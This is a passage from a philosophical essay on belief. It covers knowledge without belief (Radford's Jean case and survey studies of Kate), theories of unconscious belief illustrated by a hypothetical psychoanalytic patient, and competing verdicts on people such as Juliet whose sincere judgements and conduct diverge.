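In 1966 Colin Radford described a case that tests the requirement on an adult who can talk. Ambardekar recounts it in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*. Tom quizzes Jean, a French Canadian, on English history. Jean earnestly says he knows none. He needs prompting, answers hesitantly and is fairly sure he is wrong, but he gets five out of ten questions right, including the year Queen Elizabeth died, 1603. When Tom tells him so, Jean says he may have picked it up on a Shakespeare course or somewhere.

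Radford thought that Jean knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, because he remembered it, but did not believe it. Most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it. If they are right and Jean did know the date, then he believed something he was not disposed to assent to. So we have to deny that Jean knew, that knowledge requires belief, or that belief requires a disposition to assent.

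Many of Radford's critics denied that Jean knew. Ambardekar supports them with a dilemma. If Jean had good reason to distrust his answers, that reason undermines his claim to know. If he had no good reason, his doubt is irrational, which might make us hesitate to credit him with knowledge. The second half is weaker than the first, because people who are irrationally nervous about history exams still seem to know history. David Armstrong said that the case was too unclear to test a theory, and suggested that Jean might have had two conflicting beliefs about the date.

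The discussion stalled because philosophers disagreed about what ordinary speakers would say, so Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) surveyed some in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*. Passers-by on the University of Wisconsin's Madison campus filled out a short questionnaire in return for a candy bar. Each person read one story and answered one question about either what the character knew or what the character believed. Thirty people answered each version.

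In their version of Radford's case, Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Elizabeth's death to a friend a few hours earlier. As she reaches the last question, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, cannot recall the date, decides she will have to guess and writes "1603". In the other stories, Ben drives towards a bridge although he has read that it is closed; Juliet is here prejudiced against student athletes; Jamie, who has just watched a film in which aliens hatch in taps, shouts when her friend goes to turn one on; and Tim ignores ample evidence that his wife, Diane, is having an affair.

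| Character and fact | Would the character assent? | "Knows" | "Believes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate: Elizabeth died in 1603 | Doubtful at that moment | 87% | 37% |
| Ben: the bridge is closed | Yes | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet: her athletes are as capable as her other students | Yes | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie: only water will come out of the tap | Yes | 83% | 30% |
| Tim: Diane is cheating on him | No, he denies it | 87% | 67% |

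Across the five stories, 77% of respondents ascribed knowledge and 41% ascribed belief. The difference was statistically significant for Kate, Juliet and Jamie. To check whether people avoided "believes" only because "knows" would have been the stronger thing to say, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel had Kate write "1613", which is wrong and so cannot be something she knows. Only 27% said that she believed it. The results for "think" were less clear, since 77% said Kate thought that Elizabeth died in 1603, about as many as said she knew it. The researchers suggest that people took "think" to mean something like "guess". They may be right, but "think" is also the everyday word for belief, which makes the 37% figure for "believes" harder to interpret.

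Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the pattern with Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowing is a capacity to get something right, while believing is a tendency to act and think accordingly. A juggler can have the capacity to keep six balls in the air even if she usually drops them. Kate has the capacity to produce the date but, for the moment, little tendency to rely on it. On this account, she knows the date without clearly believing it, so her case is not a counterexample to the assent requirement.

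Tim's case is more of a threat to the view that believing something requires being disposed to assent to it. He loudly insists that his wife would never cheat, but twenty of the thirty people who answered the belief question said that he believed she was cheating. Those twenty evidently did not think that belief requires such a disposition. The sample is too small to rule out an even split in the wider population, and the story mentions flashes of suspicion that Tim quickly dismisses. Still, respondents were more willing to say that Tim believed what he denied than that Juliet believed what she openly affirmed.

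### Is Kate's belief only blocked?

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, think that Kate believes that Elizabeth died in 1603, but that her belief is dispositional rather than occurrent. The information is still in her memory, it apparently guides her "guess", and she will probably recall it once she calms down. Panic has masked her disposition to endorse the date, as the padding masks the glass's disposition to break.

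Rose and Schaffer first confirmed the original result. When the same people answered both questions about Kate, just over half said that she knew but did not believe. Rose and Schaffer then reworded the belief question so that Kate counted as believing the date if her memory still contained it, whether or not she could recall it during the exam. With this wording, 61% said that she both knew and believed.

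This wording nearly tells people the answer. They may only have been agreeing to use "believe" as the question defined it, a worry that Joshua Knobe raised with the researchers. In a subtler version, Rose and Schaffer did not change the question about Kate but first asked about Dave, who had studied just as hard but was asleep at home during the exam. 83% said that Dave believed Elizabeth died in 1603. Asked next about Kate, 47% said that she both knew and believed it, the most common answer. When the question was whether Kate was "disposed to believe" it, the figure was 55%. Many people will therefore ascribe a belief to someone who cannot express it at the time, once reminded that beliefs last through sleep. But Dave's case is easier than Kate's, because he would presumably give the date if woken and asked, whereas Kate has been asked and cannot.

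Further surveys did not end the dispute. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four more studies and argues that philosophers should stop assuming that knowledge requires belief.

If Rose and Schaffer are right about Kate, a person can believe something without being able to assent to it at the time. This weakens the requirement but does not abolish it, because Kate will confidently say "1603" once her panic passes. Jean's case is harder because he is not panicking, and nothing suggests that he would have become confident if Tom had given him another hour. He accepts the date only after Tom tells him it is right, when anyone would accept it.

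It is also risky to infer a hidden belief from a correct answer. Ambardekar imagines Saraswati, a cautious student who works out from two textbooks that Elizabeth died in 1603 if Samuel de Champlain was the "Father of New France". She suspects he was, but she suspends judgement and writes "1603" because she has to write something. Her conscious reasoning explains her answer, so we need not suppose that a hidden belief guided her. Ambardekar thinks Saraswati knows the date without fully believing it. One can doubt that she knows it, since she left a premise open, and still agree that her answer does not show that she believes it.

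### A belief one would sincerely deny

Kate only doubts the date, but the mother denies that her son smokes. Each account gives a different reason for saying that the mother does or does not believe he smokes.

The strengthened disquotational principle implies that the mother does not believe it, because she understands the sentence, has thought about it and is not being reticent, yet does not assent to it. Someone who holds that belief is a disposition to feel conviction can say that she believes it, but only if she is disposed to feel convinced and something, such as fear, masks the disposition. If fear is the mask, she should come to feel convinced, without new evidence, once her son has grown up and moved away and she has nothing left to fear. If she never did, we would have little reason to think that she had the disposition.

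If belief is readiness to act, the mother's denial that her son smokes is one piece of behaviour to weigh against her suspicion when he comes home late. But a mother who thought there was a one in five chance that he smoked might be just as suspicious. Booking him an appointment with a drugs counsellor would be better evidence, because it would make sense only if she took it to be true that he smoked. Dennett's observer would ascribe whichever belief best predicted what she did, and would have to accept being wrong about what she said. For a functionalist, her failure to assert that he smokes would not settle whether she believes it, because assertion is only a typical effect of belief.

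Schwitzgebel would look at the whole pattern, including what she feels and says to herself. Her sincere denial means she lacks much of the pattern for believing that he smokes, but her suspicion means she also lacks part of the pattern for believing that he does not, so she may be in between believing and not believing each claim. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, she can hold contradictory beliefs and voice only one. This account most readily allows for beliefs that people would deny, but it also requires the most evidence, because worry, habit or a passing suspicion could produce much of the same behaviour without a stored representation that he smokes.

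## What makes a belief unconscious, and how could its holder discover it?

Suppose the mother does believe that her son smokes. Harry would notice his belief about ties if someone mentioned them, but she has considered whether her son smokes and found no belief that he does. Every standing belief is out of mind most of the time, so a theory of unconscious belief has to explain what else is missing in her case.

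An account of unconscious belief also has to cover people who learn of such a belief from someone else. A hypothetical woman has been seeing a psychoanalyst since her father died. Her brother handled the estate. Since then she has taken back his spare key to her flat, she rereads the solicitor's letters after each of his visits, and she loses her temper when her husband suggests inviting him for Christmas. The analyst points out the pattern, and she comes to agree that she must believe her brother betrayed her. But when she asks herself whether he did, she finds no reason to think so, since the accounts are in order and he paid her share on time. Richard Moran discusses a patient in a similar position in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Grief or envy might explain her conduct just as well, but we can assume for now that the analyst is right.

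### Believing that one believes

In "Conscious Belief" (1978), Hugh Mellor proposed that to assent to something is to believe that one believes it. A man who takes an umbrella because he believes it will rain has a belief about the weather. If he also believes that he has this belief, that is a second belief, about himself, and his assent expresses it. The two beliefs are distinct, so he can have either without the other. If he has only the belief about the weather, he takes the umbrella but would not assent to "it will rain". Someone who has only the belief about himself assents sincerely but is wrong about what he believes, as might be true of a person who says the ice is safe but always goes round by the bridge.

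Augusto (2010), in *Accommodating unconscious beliefs*, similarly represents an unconscious belief as one that its holder does not believe she has. This fits both the mother and the patient before her analysis.

Mellor's account does not fit the patient once the analyst has convinced her that she believes her brother betrayed her. She now believes that he did and also believes that she believes it, so by that account she should assent to "my brother betrayed me". But if her husband asks whether her brother betrayed her, she will say that she has no reason to think so. She has learned that she holds the belief, but she is no closer to accepting it.

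Young children raise a different doubt, since a three-year-old who looks out of the window and says that it's raining seems to assent but may have little idea of what a belief is. Mellor's defenders can credit the child with a rudimentary idea of belief. To deal with the patient, they need to add that the second belief must come about in the right way.

### Awareness that seems direct

According to David Rosenthal's *Two Concepts of Consciousness* (1986), a mental state is conscious when a person has, at roughly the same time, a thought that she is in that state, and does not arrive at this thought by inference or through the senses. Normally the state itself causes the thought. The thought need not be conscious, and would be only if she had a further thought about it. This prevents an infinite series, and it explains why people rarely notice having thoughts about their thoughts, and do so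 only when they deliberately attend to their minds.

Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, discuss a case like the patient's. If someone you trust tells you that you are jealous, you may become aware of your jealousy without its becoming conscious. It is conscious only if your awareness of it seems direct to you, as if it did not depend on testimony or inference. The patient knows she drew her conclusion from the analyst's evidence, so on this theory her belief is still unconscious.

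The theory does not separate the mother from Harry, however, because Harry has no thoughts about his opinion of plaid while he is thinking about lunch. Peter Carruthers has defended a version in which a person need only be disposed to have such a thought, as Harry is. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that people are disposed to become aware of a great deal that is not yet conscious. Someone asked whether she can feel her left foot will feel it, but she may not have felt it consciously before. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain conscious experience, but the disposition can still help distinguish standing beliefs that a person would notice on considering the matter from those that she would not.

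But someone can seem to be directly aware of a belief and still not accept it. Suppose that a year later the patient has forgotten how the analyst persuaded her, and the thought that she believes her brother betrayed her now just comes to her whenever he rings. Her awareness seems direct, and the belief itself may be causing it, so on Rosenthal's theory the belief has become conscious. Yet when she goes over the accounts she still finds nothing wrong, and she still would not say that he betrayed her. Rosenthal could accept this and say that the belief is conscious but irrational. In that case, making a belief conscious does not enable its holder to assent to it, and we need a different explanation of why she can't.

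The theory also allows the seemingly direct thought to be false. Weisberg and Rosenthal consider someone who represents herself as seeing red when she is in no visual state. They say that she is in a conscious state that does not exist, much as Macbeth is aware of a dagger that is not there. In support, they cite experiments in which people fail to notice a change in an object and seem to themselves to see it as it was, though their visual systems have registered the change. This is an awkward model for belief, whatever it shows about vision. If a man wrongly thinks that he believes the ice is safe, we would normally say that he is mistaken about what he believes, not that he has a conscious belief that doesn't exist.

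### Reporting a belief and expressing it

The patient could sum up her situation as "I believe my brother betrayed me, but he didn't." From almost anyone else this would sound absurd. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is". The sentence is not a contradiction, because it can be raining when the speaker doesn't believe it, and a friend could truly say so of her. The reverse, "I believe that it's raining, but it isn't", is just as odd, although everyone has some false beliefs. This is called Moore's paradox.

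Moore explained the absurdity by saying that people imply that they believe what they assert. But either sentence would be just as absurd as a silent thought, so the explanation cannot lie only in what speech implies. A better explanation is that someone who judges that it's raining normally comes to believe it, if she did not already. Judging the first half of "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is" therefore normally makes the second half false. In "I believe that it's raining, but it isn't", the first half normally commits the speaker to there being rain, and the second half denies that there is any.

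The patient's "I believe" does not commit her to anything about her brother. She is describing herself as the analyst might describe her. Her own conduct is good evidence for the first half of her sentence, and the estate accounts are good evidence for the second. Moore's original form can make sense in the same way. A widower who still lays two places for dinner might say, "My wife is dead, but I don't believe it." He could mean this as a literal description of how he lives, though people often say such things only for effect.

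David Finkelstein uses this difference to say what makes a belief unconscious. A man who shouts "I'm furious with you!" reports his anger and also expresses it, as he would by slamming a door. If he says, "My analyst has persuaded me that I'm furious with you," he only reports it. Finkelstein proposes that a belief is conscious if its holder can express it just by saying that he has it, and unconscious if he can't. Harry can express his opinion by saying, "I think plaid ties are hideous," and he keeps that ability while he thinks about lunch. The patient can express her belief by refusing to return the key, but not by saying that she has the belief. This remains true a year later, when the thought comes to her unprompted, so Finkelstein's proposal handles that case better than Rosenthal's.

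In *What does language tell us about consciousness*, Manson (2002) makes a similar point against one of Rosenthal's arguments, which relies on "p" and "I think that p" being true under different conditions. Manson objects that this analysis leaves no room for the expressive use of "I think". For example, someone who says "I think the last bus has gone" is usually talking about the bus.

Finkelstein's main difficulty is saying what expressing a belief involves beyond sincerely reporting it. It can't just be that the speaker takes the belief to be true, since we are assuming that the patient does take it to be true that her brother betrayed her. If she must *consciously* take it to be true, the account relies on the notion it was meant to explain. *Finkelstein on the difference between conscious and unconscious belief* (2004) rejects the account and proposes instead that a belief is conscious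 if its holder has ascribed it to himself without relying on evidence about his behaviour, and is otherwise unconscious. This avoids the notion of expression but has two drawbacks. Harry's opinion of plaid would be unconscious until he first ascribed it to himself, and the patient's belief would become conscious once she had forgotten the evidence.

### Looking at oneself and looking at the facts

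Moran's work suggests that the patient's report lacks transparency. Someone who wants to know whether it's raining looks out of the window, and she does the same if you ask her whether she *believes* it's raining. She doesn't review her recent conduct for signs of the belief, because she settles the question about herself by settling the question about the weather. Moran, following Gareth Evans, calls such questions about belief "transparent" to questions about the world.

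This gives the patient two ways to find out whether she believes that her brother betrayed her. She can look at her own life as a spectator would, considering the key, the letters and her temper, and conclude that she does. Or she can decide what happened by considering the accounts and the payments, and conclude that there is no reason to think he betrayed her. For most people on most subjects, the two methods would agree, and people rarely use the first. It could not be the usual method anyway, because, as Smithies points out in *Belief and Self-Knowledge*, people can know what they believe even when the belief has no relevant effect on their behaviour. The American who never travels, for example, has no conduct from which to infer that he believes there is a church in Nice.

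On Moran's view, as Romdenh-Romluc (2007) explains it in *Suppressed Belief*, to believe something consciously is to endorse it as true, with the authority to revise it in the light of one's reasons. "Consciously" describes how a person endorses it, as "attentively" may describe how she plays the piano. The patient lacks this authority, since nothing she finds in the accounts changes what she believes about her brother. This is why she can report the belief but not express it by reporting it. Expressing it would mean endorsing a claim for which she sees no grounds.

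In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran takes up a question from two of his critics, Heal and Reginster, who asked what is supposed to be wrong with taking a spectator's view of oneself. The patient did nothing wrong by starting with that view, since she would not have found her belief by thinking about the estate. But she would be evading responsibility if she stopped there, mentioning the belief as she might mention an allergy and continuing to treat her brother as a cheat.

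When she makes up her mind, she learns what she now concludes, which may differ from what she has believed all along. She may decide that her brother is innocent and still reread the letters after his next visit. Moran accepts this, and thinks therapy aims to bring such a patient's feelings and conduct back under the control of her reasons.

Moran's view leaves it unclear what an unconscious belief could be. Romdenh-Romluc imagines someone who consciously believes that her parents treat her and her brother equally, but resents his birthday presents and tries to undermine him at their parents' house. Her psychiatrist concludes that she believes her brother is the favourite. If believing is endorsing, she must be endorsing this unconsciously, but to endorse a claim she would need to have it in mind. Romdenh-Romluc also argues that the belief can't be stored information that her brain uses the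 way a computer uses data, because reasoning could never restore her authority over something like that. This second argument is too quick, because if a person's reasoning is itself something her brain does with stored information, it could well change what is stored.

Romdenh-Romluc, drawing on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, suggests that a suppressed belief is a habit of perceiving and acting. As a climber gets better, she begins to see small ledges as footholds and reaches for them without thinking about them first. In the same way, the patient may see her brother's offer to water her plants as an attempt to get into the flat. To change, she would have to practise seeing him differently, which would explain why rereading the accounts does not help. But it is hard to see how the habit could amount to a belief that he *betrayed* her, which is a claim about the past. She might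 be just as wary if she believed only that he was sly, or that he would cheat her one day.

### Could it become conscious?

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle argued that an unconscious state has a definite content only because it can cause a conscious thought with that content. People always think about things under some aspect. A man who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H<sub>2</sub>O, although he would reach for the same glass either way. Searle held that neither a person's behaviour nor the state of his neurons is enough to settle which aspect he is thinking under. Yet while a state is unconscious, nothing is going on except activity in neurons, so its content has to depend on the conscious thought it could cause. Searle concluded that a state that could not become conscious even in principle is merely a process in the brain, not a mental state.

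The patient's belief passes this test if something such as repression is holding it back and she might one day think, "He betrayed me." The state that makes English speakers say "a big red ball" probably fails. They can learn the rule from a grammar book, but learning it does not make that state conscious. Searle's proposal therefore limits which unconscious states could be beliefs at all, while the other proposals distinguish conscious beliefs from unconscious ones.

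In *The Unity of Unconsciousness*, Crane (2017) rejects this limit because psychologists and cognitive scientists explain a good deal by appeal to unconscious mental processes, without apparent difficulty. Searle knew this and thought they should redescribe many of these processes as purely neural, so their practice does not settle the matter. A hypothetical case counts more heavily against the limit. Suppose a stroke destroys whatever would have allowed the patient's belief to become conscious and leaves everything else as it was. She still rereads the letters and keeps the key, and the same brain state still makes her do so. On Searle's view, she has lost the belief. Searle could reply that surgeons might in principle repair the damage. But if "in principle" covers surgery, enough surgery might make the grammar rule conscious too, and the limit would exclude very little.

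### Is there a separate belief to discover?

All these proposals assume that the patient has one particular state with the content *my brother betrayed me*, and they concern how she is related to it. Crane doubts that the unconscious mind contains separate beliefs of this sort. If it did, there should be a definite number of them, yet it would be absurd to tell someone that she has exactly 1,758,876 beliefs. Crane thinks that counting only core beliefs would not help, because nobody has offered a workable way to tell them from tacit ones. This argument is suggestive at best. Nobody can say exactly how many hills there are in Wales either, because it is unclear what counts as one hill, but some of them are plainly separate.

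A better argument concerns three people looking at the Houses of Parliament from Westminster Bridge, who all believe that this is the British Parliament. Alice is an expert on the constitution, Bert thinks that "British" means "English", and Carol does not distinguish Parliament from the government. They would draw very different conclusions from this supposedly shared belief, so it is hard to see what single state they share. Crane compares the sentence describing their belief to a scientific model. The physicist Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system to draw attention to the relation between the nucleus and the electrons, and the comparison was useful even though atoms are unlike solar systems in most other ways. Similarly, "she believes that this is the British Parliament" picks out one feature of a person's whole *worldview*, Crane's term for the unconscious network of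 dispositions that makes up her picture of the world.

Parts of this network may conflict. Crane borrows Dennett's example of Sam, an art critic who praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings, and extends it. Sam is asked to nominate, in secret, the best young artists for an important prize, and he leaves his son out. Perhaps he never believed that his son was a great artist, or perhaps he does believe it but is too scrupulous to promote him anonymously. Crane thinks there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether Sam believes it, because there are too many facts about his attitude to his son for one sentence to capture.

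If this is right, the analyst did not uncover a sentence that was already in the patient's mind. "He betrayed me" is one way to make sense of her conduct, but "He will cheat me if I let him" would also make sense of much of it, and "Father trusted him more than me" might too. Once she accepts the analyst's version, she may start to remember childhood quarrels as earlier betrayals, and so fit the description better than she did before. Crane therefore sees no sharp line between discovering what one believes and making up one's mind, and thinks psychoanalysis involves some of both.

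That describes Sally well, because she had no settled view about animals to find. It fits the patient less well, because she has made up her mind about the estate and what she discovered about herself conflicts with that judgment. In her case, Moran's two questions clearly have different answers. Crane also accepts that a single sentence can accurately describe many parts of a worldview. The driver who turned left at the bakery believed that the dentist was down that street, and no rival description would explain the turn as well.

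Even if "he betrayed me" is only a model of the patient's unconscious attitudes, it can be a bad one. Suppose she took back keys from her neighbour and her best friend in the same month, and now rereads every official letter. Then the analyst has probably mistaken a general fear of being cheated, which may have begun with her father's death, for a belief about her brother.

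## What does a person believe when sincere words and conduct disagree?

The patient treats her brother as a cheat but sincerely judges that he did nothing wrong. So far we have assumed that her analyst is right and that her conduct shows a belief. Anyone who thinks people believe what they sincerely judge would reject that assumption. Three examples from Schwitzgebel make the possible answers easier to compare, because they leave out the analyst and describe the person's behavior in much more detail.

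### Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben

Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the research on race and intelligence and often argues, sincerely, that all races are equally intelligent. Yet when she looks around her class on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a clever remark, although her black students make them as often as the others do. These reactions affect her marking. When she helps to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to conclude that a black applicant is intelligent than she would for a white one.

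Kaipeng has read the Stoics, can recite their arguments that death is not bad, and is convinced by them. But he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. He also regrets the deaths of good people, partly for their sake, and tries to stay alive for reasons besides duty.

Ben reads an email saying that the bridge he crosses on his way to work will be closed for a month. He immediately realises that he will have to go another way. The next morning he drives towards the bridge anyway and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. He does the same the day after. He also forgets to allow extra time, and he persuades his wife to collect the dry cleaning, though his new route goes past the cleaner's.

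Juliet and Kaipeng may know exactly how they react and be trying to change, whereas Ben doesn't notice his mistake until he reaches the bridge. Kaipeng has an obvious motive for reacting as he does, since he wants to live, but Ben gains nothing by driving to a closed bridge. A reminder at breakfast would probably be enough to prevent Ben's mistake that day, whereas Juliet could give a lecture on racial equality and undervalue a black student's essay an hour later. None of the three has to be deceiving themselves, although people in similar cases sometimes are.

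Philosophers have given five verdicts on people like Juliet: she believes what she judges to be true, she believes what she acts on, she shifts between the two, she believes both at once, or she is somewhere in between. Schwitzgebel admits that his opponents did not write about exactly these cases, so they could give different verdicts on some of them.

### Believing what one judges

Aaron Zimmerman thinks that a person's beliefs match their considered judgements. His example, much like Ben's, is someone who absent-mindedly carries the rubbish to where the bin used to be. We would not call this person ignorant or argue that the bin has moved, as we might with someone who really believed it was still there. Schwitzgebel replies that our reactions are more mixed. We would not argue with Ben either, but we might well tell him it was stupid to assume that the bridge was open. We can praise Juliet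 for her grasp of the research, but hardly for deep egalitarian convictions.

If Juliet believes only what she judges, something other than belief must explain her reactions. Tamar Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2008) proposes that such reactions come from an *alief*, a state in which a representation, a feeling and a readiness to move are linked by association. Her example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors believe that the glass will hold, or they would not step onto it, but some still tremble and cling to the sides. Their alief combines the appearance of a sheer drop, fear, and an urge to retreat. Seeing the canyon through the floor sets off all three at once, whatever they believe about the glass.

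The visitors readily say that the walkway is safe, so they are not deceiving themselves. They do not think they are taking a risk, and they have not forgotten about the glass, since anyone who had would react more strongly than by hesitating.

A person can have an alief without accepting the representation as true. The psychologist Paul Rozin and two colleagues had people watch an experimenter pour sugar into two empty bottles. The participants then labelled one bottle as table sugar and the other as "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened from the second bottle. They knew that the bottle contained sugar, but the association with cyanide put them off.

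Alief explains part of Ben's case. Gendler once travelled to a meeting without her wallet, so she borrowed cash from a friend, then started looking for the wallet to put the cash in. Holding a lot of money triggered her habit, and the sight of a familiar junction might trigger Ben's. But no junction was in sight when he asked his wife to collect the dry cleaning. In that case, he seems to have failed to use what he had read rather than acted out of habit.

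Juliet is harder to explain in this way. Schwitzgebel agrees that a man trembling on a glass floor believes the floor is solid, because he departs from the pattern of that belief only narrowly and has some excuse. Juliet departs from the pattern of her professed belief much more widely, including in her conclusions about essays and job applicants. An alief could make her uneasy around black students, and her unease might lower the marks she gives, as a bad smell in the room might, without any belief about intelligence. But she also sincerely judges that a particular applicant is not very able and that a particular essay is mediocre. Anyone who says that people believe what they judge has to count those judgements as beliefs too, and over a career they form a pattern that does not fit her general belief in equality.

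Gendler's main reason for separating belief from alief is that beliefs change as soon as the evidence does, while aliefs change only with habit. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues against both claims. One of its examples is a man who says there is nothing wrong with eating meat. No description of the meat industry changes his mind, but a visit to a slaughterhouse would. To show that aliefs can respond to evidence, the paper cites white students who became less biased over time when they shared a room with a black student. This example is weaker, because living together could have given the students new associations without their treating anything as evidence.

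Neil Levy accepts that biases of this kind have something like the structure of a belief, but thinks they enter into too few inferences to be beliefs. He calls them "patchy endorsements". *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* points out that the beliefs people acknowledge are patchy too. Someone may be unable to think of a four-letter word ending in "-eny" but spell "deny" correctly when asked. Biases also draw on other information. An employer who treats a CV differently because the name sounds black must be using some knowledge about names.

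Zimmerman's more recent view is that the more automatic an action is, the smaller the part belief plays in it. Mandelbaum (2019), in *Assimilation and control*, objects that the same states cause automatic and controlled actions. For example, the driver who turned left at the bakery relied on the same belief about the dentist's location that she would have used to plan the route carefully.

### Believing what one acts on

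David Hunter gives the opposite verdict. He holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would achieve one's goals if the belief were true. People can therefore have "alienated" beliefs, which they judge to be false or unjustified. Hunter compares these to the desire of a smoker who wishes he did not want a cigarette. On this account, Juliet would believe that black people are less intelligent, even though she would repudiate that belief whenever she thought about it.

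This verdict gives her students the information they most need. If one black student asks another whether to take Juliet's class, "she doesn't think we're as smart as the white students" is a fair warning. Schwitzgebel sees the appeal of this view, and if he had to attribute either the racist belief or the egalitarian one to her, he would choose the racist one. But he objects that arguing is also part of Juliet's conduct. She takes the egalitarian side in debates, and blatant racism shocks her. Because she repudiates the racist belief, she lacks part of what it takes to hold it, so he thinks that being alienated from a belief is one way of only partly having it.

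A theory about conscious thought also leads to a verdict like Hunter's. *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* considers the possibility that only sensory states are conscious, and that what we call a conscious thought is usually just a sentence we imagine hearing. All beliefs would then be unconscious. A woman who sincerely denies being biased would have no conscious belief that could override her bias. The sentence she imagines hearing might at best encourage other unconscious beliefs to form. But even if this theory is right, something must produce the sentence. Juliet expresses the same view year after year and defends it against new objections, which suggests that she also has a lasting unconscious state that favours equality.

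### Shifting between the two

Rowbottom (2007), in *"In-Between Believing" and Degrees of Belief*, suggested that people like Juliet may have a *degree of belief*, or level of confidence, that is very sensitive to context. This explains Kaipeng's case well. In the barracks he has only the arguments to consider, but on the battlefield it matters a great deal whether the Stoics are right, and the same arguments may no longer seem good enough.

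Schwitzgebel objects that this view seems to leave open what Juliet believes when she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about anyone's race, though people do not lose their beliefs when they think about something else. He also objects that she could have both attitudes at once, for example while undervaluing a black student's essay on racial equality and agreeing with its conclusion.

Rowbottom replies in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* that the woman's confidence need not change every time her situation does. It might stay high while she mows the lawn, washes up and sleeps, and fall only when she meets or imagines someone who is not white. This answers the first objection. As for the essay, Rowbottom suggests that her confidence may fluctuate too fast for anyone to notice, or that she may be wrong about how confident she is. Rapid fluctuation is possible but would be very hard to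 detect. If she is wrong about her confidence, then while she reads the essay she sincerely affirms equality without believing it, which is what Hunter concludes about that moment.

Rowbottom claims only that shifting is a serious possibility, and expects different verdicts to be right for different people. Shifting is most plausible for Ben. When he reads the email, everything about him fits the belief that the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel is willing to say that Ben fully believes it then and slips into an in-between state later.

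### Believing both, in separate places

Schwitzgebel tentatively attributes to Brie Gertler the view that Juliet holds both beliefs. In *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, Gertler (2011) argues that the judgement a person forms when considering a question may differ from the standing belief she already had. If both count as beliefs, Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent and also that they are not. But Gertler takes no position on whether such judgements are beliefs, and *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* interprets Gertler as saying that only the states behind the conduct are beliefs.

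Schwitzgebel finds it unhelpful to say simply that Juliet believes both what she sincerely says and what her conduct suggests. It is like describing a computer as both reliable and unreliable. To make that description clear, we would have to say that the computer runs well except after a print job, and calling it both reliable and unreliable would then add nothing.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that attributing both beliefs helps explain the conflict, because the two could be stored separately, in what they call fragments. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that a street and a railway ran roughly parallel, and also that one ran north–south and the other east–west. He could hold all three beliefs as long as he didn't consider them together. Similarly, Juliet may have a racist belief that affects whom she avoids in the street and an egalitarian one that she uses in speaking and planning.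 Calling her "in between" redescribes this conflict without explaining it.

Fragmentation is a real explanation, but it needs independent evidence. If the only sign of two fragments is that Juliet says one thing and does another, then the fragments merely restate the problem. Fragmentation also has to explain how the fragments persist when Juliet so often notices the conflict between them. Lewis's beliefs survived because he never compared them, but Juliet might compare hers every week, since she may know about her bias, catch herself reacting, and try to read a black student's comments generously.

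Schwitzgebel adds that even representationalists count a stored representation as a belief only if the rest of the mind can use it widely enough. If Juliet has two conflicting representations and can use each only in part, she may be in between believing and not believing on a representationalist theory too.

### Somewhere in between

Schwitzgebel himself considers Juliet an in-between case. He argues that there must be such cases, starting from Gilbert Ryle's example of a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells people so, skates warily, imagines accidents and warns others. If he fails to warn someone because he would enjoy watching them fall in, he has an excuse, and his silence does not count against the belief. But not every exception can have an excuse, or we could ascribe any belief to anyone. Some people will therefore have only part of the pattern that goes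 with a belief, and there is no sharp line between enough of it and too little.

"Believes" would then be vague in the way "tall" is. A man who is five foot eleven is tall for some purposes and not for others, and the most informative answer is to give his height. Similarly, we can say that Juliet believes in racial equality if we want to know which side she will take in a debate, and deny that she does if we are advising a black student. A careful description would list what she is disposed to do, without adding a verdict on whether she believes it. A single level of confidence, such as 60 per cent, would not describe her, because she is completely sure when she argues but reacts quite differently when she marks students' work.

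Jenson (2015) draws a more radical conclusion from such conflicts, that perhaps we should give up the word "belief". Jenson argues that if something exists, independent ways of detecting it should give the same result, yet psychological studies of what people report and of how they behave often give very different results about what they believe. But these studies look at subjects on which words and conduct are likely to conflict. Most people who say that a class starts at two also turn up at two, and it would be hard to explain such ordinary agreement without something very like a belief.

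### Conduct that does not come from a belief

All five verdicts try to explain Juliet's conduct by what she believes. Crane and Farkas think this is a mistake in many cases. They suggest that Juliet may simply like her white students better, which would be unjust but would not be a belief about intelligence. They see no need for alief either, because we already know that fear and disgust do not respond to our reasoning. We can just say that the visitors on the Skywalk are afraid.

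This fits Kaipeng's case well. He can want very much to live without believing that death is bad, just as someone can want another drink while believing it would do her no good. But his regret when others die is harder to explain as a desire of his own, because he seems to regard their deaths as bad for them.

Preference explains Juliet's case less well, at least as Schwitzgebel describes her. Liking white students better could explain why she invites only them to meetings after class, but not why a black student's clever remark surprises her, because surprise depends on what she expected rather than whom she likes. Crane and Farkas concede that Schwitzgebel can describe his own character however he wants, but say their point is about the many real people who resemble her. They also think some of these people may be in a state between belief and preference, with nothing in their dispositions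 to settle which of the two it is.

### Choosing what to call a belief

If the facts allow more than one answer about what someone believes, we may have to decide how to use the word "believe". Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues that this decision should depend partly on its practical effects. He describes Daniel, a graduate student who says with complete conviction that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as anyone else. Daniel argues about this with his uncle, and he tips generously. But he defers to doctors and lawyers without thinking, and never to waiters. He sees nothing wrong when a well-dressed man interrupts a shop assistant who is serving a shabby customer, but he would find it rude if the shabby customer interrupted.

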